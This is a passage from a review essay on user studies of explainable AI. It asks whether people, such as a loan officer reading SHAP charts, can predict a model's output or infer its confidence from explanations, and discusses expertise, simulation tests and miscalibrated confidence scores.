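One study seems to suggest that background hardly matters. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained programs to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals, such as eating dots, surviving or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to work out a program's goal from an explanation of its play. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

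| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the program's future rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Towers and colleagues tried to predict each person's accuracy from their age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and of the game. They got an R² of 0.221 and concluded that no characteristic predicted performance. But a single R² for the whole regression cannot show that no individual characteristic mattered. Kaur and colleagues treated an adjusted R² of 0.27 as a large effect. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an adjusted R² includes a penalty for the number of predictors. If the regression by Towers and colleagues had five predictors, its adjusted R² would be about 0.18, which is lower than 0.27 but not zero.

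A bigger problem is that luck strongly influenced the scores. Each person answered 16 questions and got 35% right on average. Even if everyone had the same ability, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The actual scores ranged from 6% to 56%, which is roughly the spread that luck alone would produce among 100 people. A test this noisy can't show whether expertise matters. It gives better evidence that the choice of explanation matters, because each explanation's average comes from 400 answers. A saliency map or a description of one move may contain too little information for anyone to identify the program's long-term goal.

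Two later studies compared people with different amounts of technical experience more directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts of a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. They then answered ten questions about the data, the model and the charts, including how small changes to a passenger's details would affect the prediction. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, and the two groups were about equally sure of their answers.

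With groups this small, the 6.7-point difference is less than its standard error of about 7 points, so it is not evidence that novices are better. The groups also overlapped in their scores on an AI literacy test. The researchers set a cut-off of 67% for experts but reassigned some people after interviewing them about their experience, so seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cut-off and one of the 12 experts had scored below it. Most of the novices were studying for or working in technical jobs, so they were not lay people.

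The study's more useful finding is how differently the two groups worked. Novices spent 12.1% of their time on the tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts. Novices also examined each chart closely and went back to the charts before answering. Experts looked at one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and often relied on their own expectations. Some experts were also unsure what the numbers meant. After reading the tutorial, one still could not say whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It is not, and an officer who read it as one would get the wrong total.

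Expertise was also hard to measure. Naqvi and colleagues had to abandon their first round of recruitment, 400 people with high scores on the literacy test, after interviews revealed that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers also dropped a questionnaire on which almost everyone rated their own AI literacy highly. Studies that rely on self-reported experience, including the 2020 survey, may therefore be wrong about how much expertise matters.

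The other study, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), suggests that experience doesn't stop people from reading explanations carelessly. In it, 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model, with or without explanation tools. Those with static GAM or SHAP charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers argue that people settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. In exploratory analyses, neither prior experience nor a more accurate understanding of the tools appeared to prevent this. Participants who were more sceptical and less sure of themselves tended to answer more accurately.

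Technical knowledge therefore seems to help most with knowing what the numbers represent and what to do with them. An officer could learn this from a short lesson on log-odds and base values, without several years in data science. But the lesson helps only if the officer applies it to each chart, and the experts in these studies often didn't look closely enough to apply what they knew.

### What subject knowledge adds

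Knowing lending well gives an officer a different advantage. Ford and Keane isolated the effect of this kind of knowledge in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022) by testing the same 96 English speakers on familiar and unfamiliar material. A neural network classified handwritten digits, either the usual Arabic numerals or numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw each classification with three similar examples from the training data and rated whether it was correct. The researchers deliberately included 9 misclassified images in every set of 21.

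| | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognised | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a correct classification | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on an error | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Participants had seen a printed version of every numeral, so they could compare shapes in either script. With Kannada, they didn't know how much a handwritten numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. The examples did not make up for this, and people spent no more time on the Kannada errors even though they missed most of them. But everyone saw the examples, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

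These participants were judging whether the answer was right, not how confident the model was. Subject knowledge helps people spot errors because they can work out the answer themselves, but it may make the model's confidence harder to infer. An experienced officer who finds an application easy may assume the model was confident, when it could have been close to undecided.

Research on trust also suggests that people use subject knowledge to form their own view of a case. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts did an investment task with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants were told why particular factors affect an investment. Those participants made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported less trust in it. They could use what they had learned to overrule the assistant without knowing how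 confident it was.

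## How well can people predict a model's output from an explanation?

Predicting the model's decision should be easier than working out its confidence, because the loan officer needs only the sign of the bars' total, not its size. Simulation tests measure how well people do the easier task of predicting the decision.

### A task that prior knowledge can't solve

People can often guess a model's output from what they know about the subject, so a good score doesn't show that they used the explanation. Baer and colleagues, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which such knowledge was useless because each case was a meaningless wavy line. A simulated AI put the line in class A if one short stretch contained a peak, and in class B if that stretch contained a valley. The rest of the line varied at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation,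 a heatmap laid over the line, to find the stretch that mattered. The heatmap didn't show whether that stretch contained a peak or a valley, so people couldn't tell the class from the colours alone.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each classified 20 training lines and saw the AI's answer after each one, then classified 20 test lines without feedback. The heatmap was visible throughout. It marked the right stretch of the line for one group, and the researchers shifted it sideways for the other three so that it overlapped that stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

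| Correctness of the heatmap | Average test score | Standard deviation (points) | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

With fully correct heatmaps, the 51 participants averaged 69%, where guessing would score 50%, but they fell into two very different groups. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which would happen about once in 170 attempts by guessing. The other 28 cannot have averaged more than 60%. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%, and scores varied only slightly more than the 11 points expected from luck alone. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

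The researchers suggest that further errors hardly matter below a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. They could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. But the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a 15-point drop to a 2-point gain.

Some people predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described peaks and valleys when asked what pattern the AI used. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. They may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to describe how, so a wrong description doesn't prove that someone misunderstood the model. Other people could state the rule but still scored lower. Of the 17 who named the right rule with heatmaps that were 85% correct, only eight scored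 80% or more.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show how much a correct heatmap helped or whether a misplaced one was worse than none. A few lines may also have been ambiguous even to someone who applied the rule perfectly, so the highest achievable score may have been below 100%. Still, the rule was simple, and more than half of a well-educated group given entirely correct explanations scored below 80%. They also got immediate feedback, whereas an officer learning to read a new kind of explanation may get none.

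### Which explanations help?

In earlier experiments with real models, explanations improved people's predictions in some settings but not in others. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation for models that judged either whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME weights, an if–then rule, a similar example, a series of edits that would flip the prediction, and a combination of all four. Before seeing any explanations, the study's 32 students predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes.

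Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. The similar examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18. The combination, which gave people the most information, produced no clear gain. Since the researchers made 20 such comparisons, one statistically significant result would be unsurprising even if none of the explanations worked. The intervals were also wide, so the researchers could easily have missed real gains. Some students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could not look at again while predicting.

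A feature attribution can leave out what a reader needs to predict a model's output. In one case, the model rated a review as positive, but changed its answer when the researchers swapped a few words. LIME had given five words in the original review weights of less than 0.04 each, compared with a baseline of 0.91. Three of those words were among the ones swapped, but readers couldn't tell from the weights that changing them would matter. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right on this case. Later work has reused the before-and-after design. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to test language models' own explanations.

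Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of saliency map on 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. One group got maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model. The table shows accuracy in the third round, with the most successful kind of map in each case.

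| Images | No map | Unrelated map | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

The maps were most useful for huskies and wolves, because the model was using the background instead of the animal, and a map that highlighted the snow made the rule obvious. On the foxes, no kind of map was significantly better than no map. Colin and colleagues argue that a saliency map shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. A highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model is using its pointed shape or its narrowness, and two species of fox have similar ears. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Baer and colleagues' participants had the same problem,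 since a heatmap could show them the right stretch, but they still had to work out that the peaks and valleys mattered.

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with a standard computed score for faithfulness. More faithful maps were no more useful, and if anything slightly less. This seems to conflict with the effect of correctness in Baer and colleagues' experiment with the wavy lines, but the six methods also differed in how complicated their maps looked, which could mask a benefit of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues changed only the heatmap's position, so their experiment is better evidence that correctness matters. The errors they introduced were also much larger than the usual differences between methods.

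Showing people the model itself does not always help either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Some saw a model that used two features and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, some people saw the model's formula and others only its predictions. The simplest formula was

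price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and the models gave the same rounded price for each ordinary apartment, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, people had to guess the model's price before seeing it. Those with the two-feature formula came closest, as expected. Those with the eight-feature formula did worst, although they had everything they needed to calculate the price exactly. People who saw no formula and had to rely on past predictions did better. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result.

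The apartment study is the closest of these studies to the officer's problem, because participants had to estimate a number instead of choosing a class. A chart with eight labelled bars and no printed total requires a similar sum. The study suggests that many people will skip the sum or get it wrong, and that adding bars to complete the chart may make their estimates worse.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

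Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test because a method that simply stated the model's prediction would otherwise get a perfect score.

In other studies, people can see the explanation while they predict the output, and their scores are much higher. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a text classifier that highlights the passages related to each concept it uses. People predicted its output correctly for 80.8% of beer reviews without explanations and 98.3% with them. For news stories, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.7%. Some of this gain may come from highlights that make the answer obvious, and that part would not show that people could predict the model's behaviour on a new review.

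Hiding the class names doesn't stop an explanation from scoring well just by naming the class. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests that use language models in place of human participants. Some of these tests replace names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the language model has to learn the classes from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that just named the class. It beat every real concept-based method because it revealed that Class 0 meant surgeon, even though it contained no information about how the model being explained decides.

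A test of whether people understand a model in general has to prevent the explanation from giving away the output. The officer, however, is trying to infer one decision from the explanation of that decision, and may use any clue it contains. Tests that hide the explanation are harder than the officer's task, because people have to learn how the model tends to behave and apply that to new cases. Tests that leave the explanation visible, which Rawshan and colleagues also ran, are closer to the officer's task. Results from such tests suggest that people can recover the output very accurately when an explanation points clearly to one answer.

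### Guessing the right answer instead of the model's

People also tend to predict that a model will answer as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that people predicted an image classifier's correct answers better than its mistakes, because they are good at recognising images and expected the same of the classifier. A follow-up, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), proposes that people start from their own belief about the answer, then adjust it towards what the explanation suggests. An explanation is therefore most useful when the model's answer will differ from the one its user would give.

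The apartment study included an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the two-feature formula gives an absurd $1.5 million. People who couldn't see the formula guessed that the model would predict a lower price. They apparently noticed the odd layout and assumed that the model would adjust for it, but it couldn't take the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms into account.

Hase and Bansal used test cases on which the model was wrong half the time. This protects a test against people who give their own answers instead of predicting the model's, but only if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Poché and colleagues had language models simulate a target model from a description of the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of its behaviour. On several balanced datasets, the simulators still matched the target model more than 70% of the time. Even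 a simulator that matched all of the target's correct answers would need to share at least 40% of its errors to score that high. Adding explanations changed few of the predictions.

These predictors were language models, and people may share fewer mistakes with a classifier. The finding is still a reason to distrust any simulation score reported without a no-explanation baseline. Likewise, the officer may correctly predict "approve" for an obviously good application without looking at the chart. In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations made the clearest difference when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. For the officer, the equivalent would be borderline applications.

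### Feeling sure of having understood

Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them, but the two measures often give different results. In the wavy-line experiment, 59% of people shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among people shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed, even though their test scores were close to chance. Ratings were related to test scores only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, where the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. Even in that group, the relationship held mostly among people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, people who felt they understood did no better than people who didn't.

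Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. The ratings did not predict whether a student then got the counterfactual question right. Students rated the combined explanation among the highest, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy. People can also understand a model better without noticing. In Sun and colleagues' test on beer reviews, every kind of explanation made people more accurate and slightly less confident than they were without one.

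The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* links this kind of overconfidence to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand complex systems better than they do. One study it covers found that people lowered their ratings after they had to apply their understanding. A few practice predictions might therefore show officers how much they had missed in a chart, but only if someone tells them the answers.

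### Does predicting the model help people make decisions?

The most serious objection to simulation tests is that people don't have to predict a model's output in their jobs. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task that used the same material. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

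In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, a different group of 102 people saw the AI's answer and gave their own. Of these, 65 also saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer, all cases | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted the AI's answer, explanation wrong | 40% | 41% |
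| Own decision correct, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

A designer relying on the prediction task would choose the similar meals because they were more popular and equally informative in that task. People who made actual decisions preferred and trusted the lists, but were more likely to accept wrong answers when they had the lists. The prediction scores did not show this difference in overreliance.

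Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept that answer. People rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so they may have skipped them more readily. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, most preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. This fits the theory, but the sample is too small to establish it.

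The experiment is weaker evidence against simulation tests than its title suggests. It compared only two kinds of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them on either task. The explanations did differ in how much people preferred them and in how people handled the AI's errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so these are unlikely to be due to chance. But the prediction task was weak. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, 11 points above the participants' average. A better-designed test might have detected a difference in accuracy.

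The apartment experiments led to a similar conclusion with many more people. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, and were no better at avoiding its mistakes. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's absurd price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't see one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In their fourth experiment, a message pointing out the layout removed the difference, which supports that explanation.

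Success at simulation is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will improve decisions. Baer and colleagues defend simulation as a minimal requirement because an explanation is unlikely to help in practice if people can't use it to predict the model even under controlled conditions. Their argument is reasonable for explanations meant to teach people how a model works, but less convincing for those meant to help people catch errors, because the similar meals helped people do this better than the lists did without making the AI any easier to predict.

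The objection matters less if we only ask whether people can infer an output from an explanation, because a simulation test measures that directly when the explanation stays on the screen. But participants in these tests have nothing else to do, so their scores measure what people can infer when they try. An officer who has a pile of applications and can already see the model's recommendation has much less reason to try.

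## Can people tell a confident prediction from an uncertain one by its explanation?

The most direct test would be to show people the explanation without the model's confidence, ask them how confident the model was, and compare their answers with the true figure. The loan officer, for example, would look at each bar chart and estimate the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Like a simulation test, a test of whether people can infer confidence from explanations would need a group that sees the cases and the model's answers without explanations. An officer who finds an application borderline may correctly guess that the model was unsure without seeing the explanation. Another group should see the stated confidence, to show how well people do when they only have to read it. The cases also need to include many uncertain predictions. If the model is very confident about nine applications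 in ten, someone who always answers "very confident" will be right 90% of the time.

The researchers would have to score how well officers tell confident predictions from uncertain ones, as well as their average error, because an officer who answers 75% every time may come fairly close on average without telling any two predictions apart.

Few studies come close to this design. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, proposed that a good explanation should make people aware of the model's uncertainty, improve their understanding and help them trust the model appropriately, and noted that few studies had examined some of these goals. Most experiments measure something easier to record. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) measured how accurately people did a task before, during and after getting help from an AI, and found that explanations helped no more than the AI's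 prediction alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) asked people how confident they were in their own decisions, not how confident they thought the model was. Other studies record how often people adopt the model's answer, but people may knowingly follow an unsure model if they are even less sure themselves.

### Asking people how uncertain the AI was

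*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this directly. In two experiments, 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw the AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. The researchers asked them whether the AI's uncertainty was low or high.

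| | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Certain predictions that people called certain | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Uncertain predictions that people called certain | 77.8% | 78.3% |

Participants called most predictions certain, whether they were or not. For digits, they recognised 84.3% of the certain predictions but only 22.2% of the uncertain ones. The AUROC for a two-way judgement like this is the average of the two success rates. It was 0.53 for digits and 0.54 for reviews, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

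These figures combine different styles of explanation, and one style may have worked better than the others. The researchers also measured uncertainty in a way that people may find hard to guess. They ran each case through the network many times with random parts switched off, and counted the AI as uncertain if its answers varied a lot. This uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so a digit can look clear to a person and still leave the AI uncertain.

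The study also recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and explanations seem to have made them worse at telling its certain predictions from its uncertain ones. Among people who judged reviews without explanations, the odds of agreeing were about nine times higher for certain predictions than for uncertain ones. They had no score to go by, so they presumably noticed something in the reviews themselves. With inductive explanations (which generalise from examples) or deductive ones (which apply a rule), the odds were only three to four times higher. With abductive explanations (which look for the most likely reason), people were no more likely to agree with the AI's certain predictions than with its uncertain ones.

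Compared with no explanation, abductive explanations in the digit experiment made people less likely to agree with predictions the model was certain about and more likely to agree with uncertain ones. The analysis accounted for whether the AI was right, but the results could still depend on which digits and reviews the researchers chose. They do show why the group without explanations matters, since people may start with some sense of when the model is sure, and an explanation that makes every answer look reasonable can weaken that sense.

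### Do people follow confident predictions more often?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured participants' behaviour. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 from eight facts about each person, taken from the census data that Kaur and colleagues used in their 2020 study. In the first experiment, 72 participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. The researchers chose eight of the 40 from each 10-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so uncertain predictions were as common as confident ones.

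Half the participants saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Everyone gave their own answer first, then chose between that answer and the model's. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to the model's answer when they could see that it disagreed with theirs.

When people couldn't see the model's confidence score, they chose its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. When they could see the score, they chose the model's answer significantly more often when it was over 80% confident, and seemingly a little less often when it was under 60% confident. The pattern was the same when the researchers hid the model's answer and people had to decide whether to use it.

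However, seeing the score did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people, so rejecting its uncertain answers did not help.

The second experiment replaced the score with a SHAP chart, but only nine people took part. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 18 people from the first experiment, nine who had seen only the model's prediction and nine who had also seen its confidence. The people with charts switched at about the same rate whether the model was confident or not, as did those who saw only the prediction. The people with charts also switched significantly less often overall than those who saw the score.

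Missing information probably doesn't explain this result, because the chart had a bar for each of the eight facts and another for the base value, and participants could in principle have added them up. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without machine-learning training would not realise this, and that participants may instead have checked whether the longest bars made sense. In two low-confidence examples, the main reason for predicting a high income was marital status, which is sensible but would often be the main reason in confident predictions too.

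The study is too weak to settle whether explanations help people separate confident predictions from uncertain ones, though Papantonis and Belle cite it as finding that they don't. It had nine participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. Each participant judged eight cases in each band of confidence and could switch only on cases where they had first disagreed with the model, so each switching rate came from fewer than 72 decisions. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to estimate the model's confidence.

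### Papantonis and Belle's experiment

Papantonis and Belle ran their own experiment with 112 people, using the same census data but raising the salary threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. After 12 practice cases, participants judged 16 more. The model was less than 65% confident on half of these and more than 80% confident on the other half. In each case, participants gave an answer, saw some information from the model and then gave a final answer. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model, how well they understood its decision and how much they trusted its prediction.

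The four groups saw increasing amounts of information. The table shows whether their ratings were clearly higher when the model was confident.

| What the group saw | Reliance higher? | Trust higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No | No |
| Prediction and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus how often each kind of prediction is right | No | No |
| All of the above, plus SHAP charts | No | Yes |

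Reliance therefore depended on the model's confidence only in the group that saw the score without further information. The 2023 version of the paper gives the difference in reliance as 9.8%, and the 2025 journal version gives it as 19.44%, with the same test statistic. Both figures fit a difference of about 0.7 points if the first is a share of the seven-point scale and the second is relative to the lower rating.

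The extra information may have removed the effect because it showed the third and fourth groups that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a salary below $100,000, but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. Someone who sees 85% confidence next to that 59% has good reason to doubt the score. Reliance also depended about three times as much on people's own confidence as on the model's, so it is a poor measure of how well they could judge the model's confidence.

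The experiment cannot show whether people can infer confidence from explanations alone, because everyone who saw a SHAP chart also saw the score. These participants also had to answer at least two of three questions about the charts correctly before taking part, which excluded the people who found the charts hardest to read.

The trust ratings are a little more informative. The third and fourth groups saw the same numbers, but only the fourth also saw charts, and only its trust was clearly higher when the model was confident. Perhaps the charts for confident predictions looked more convincing. But a clear effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differed, and the fourth group's screening test may also have affected the result.

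Explanations did improve people's understanding of the model. On nine multiple-choice questions at the end, people who had seen explanation charts did better than those who had seen only predictions at identifying important features, predicting the model's output and choosing changes that would alter that output. They were no better at spotting the model's errors.

The largest gap was on a question about the most important feature in a particular case, which 64.3% of the chart group and nobody in the other groups answered correctly. This is strange because the other groups had about 84 people, and random guessing would have produced about ten correct answers even with all eight features as options. The right answer probably seemed implausible to anyone who hadn't seen the charts, so the question may exaggerate how much the charts helped in general. None of the nine questions asked how confident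 the model was.

### Do explanations add anything to a stated score?

Designers who can display a model's confidence may want to know whether explanations still help people decide when to follow the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

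Everyone who had help from the AI saw its confidence, and some also saw explanations. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

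This overall result combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right but hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

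The experiment also tested an "adaptive" explanation, which added evidence for the AI's second choice when its confidence was below a threshold (about 89% for the reviews). A reader who sees evidence for both choices can tell that the model was less sure. People agreed with these less confident predictions less often, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. To overrule the AI successfully, they also had to know the right answer. Because the confidence score was also on the screen, the experiment can't show whether people would have recognised the uncertainty from the explanation alone.

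González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, got a different result with factual questions. Participants decided whether to accept or reject answers that a system had found in Wikipedia. Each group had 75 people, and each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. The explanation was either the sentence containing the answer or the longer passage around it, and it always came with the model's confidence.

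| What people heard or saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2% |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% |
| The same plus a passage, spoken | 70.4% |
| The same plus a sentence, spoken | 75.6% |
| The same plus a sentence, on screen | 74.7% |
| The same plus a passage, on screen | 77.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the spoken versions, because no group saw the confidence on a screen without an explanation. Adding a one-sentence explanation to the spoken confidence raised accuracy by 7.5 points and reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 40% to 34%. A spoken passage was not significantly better than confidence alone, and nearly 65% of the people who heard one said it was too long.

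### Why the two studies disagree

González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because they gave people new information. Highlighting words in a beer review only points to text the reader can already see. With a sentence from Wikipedia, the reader can learn a new fact and check the AI's answer against it.

But new information can't be the whole reason, because the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study also contained arguments that people might not have thought of. One of the researchers had adapted or written an argument for each option, so wrong answers came with supporting arguments too. A Wikipedia sentence, by contrast, wasn't written to defend the AI's answer, so it may contradict the answer if the answer is wrong.

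In one example, an AI was asked how many teams play in baseball's National League and answered 30 with 60% confidence. Its evidence was a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. A careful reader could have used that sentence to correct the answer to 15, but many participants accepted 30, apparently because the sentence shared so many words with the question. Such mistakes made up 30% to 35% of people's errors with explanations. Another 60% to 65% came from evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question.

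The choice of questions also favoured explanations. González and colleagues removed questions that the AI had answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer. Unconvincing evidence was therefore a better sign of an error in their test than in everyday use, where a right answer sometimes comes with a useless passage.

The participants judged whether answers were right, not how confident the model was. The baseball sentence proves that 30 is wrong but doesn't indicate that the model's confidence was 60%. Similarly, a loan officer who saw a payslip contradicting the income on an application could reject the model's answer without learning how confident the model was. Being able to catch a wrong answer this way may be more useful for oversight than knowing the model's confidence, but it requires evidence the officer can check, which a SHAP chart doesn't provide.

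### What if the stated score is wrong?

The stated scores in these experiments were fairly trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched its accuracy, and the other two teams adjusted their models' scores to improve the match. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when confidence and accuracy match poorly. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

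| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points |

People with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right advice. Only 29% of the underconfident group and 26% of the overconfident group answered correctly when asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Random guessing would have scored 33%.

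But they had little chance of noticing, because they got no feedback on whether the AI was right. Even with feedback, someone would need to keep track of about 80 answers to tell 70% accuracy from 80% with reasonable certainty.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each answer during practice. About three-quarters then described the AI's confidence correctly. But the warning also lowered their trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before, and people working with the overconfident AI rejected more good advice. Their final decisions did not improve significantly. The results suggest that people treat a warning about the AI's confidence score as a warning about the whole system.

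Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, reported a larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the label fitted the answer, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

The researchers varied whether the AI's confidence label matched its correctness on a particular puzzle. They describe the result as an effect of calibration, but what they varied is closer to discrimination, since even a calibrated AI will sometimes be right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Anyone who pays attention to the labels will do worse when they are misleading, so the result mainly shows that people paid attention to them. When the AI was right but had low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they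 accepted the right one.

### Learning to correct the score

People can learn to correct a misleading confidence score if they get enough feedback. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each of the 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

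| Stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, the AI was more likely to be right when it stated low confidence. People improved there too, but 44% of them failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

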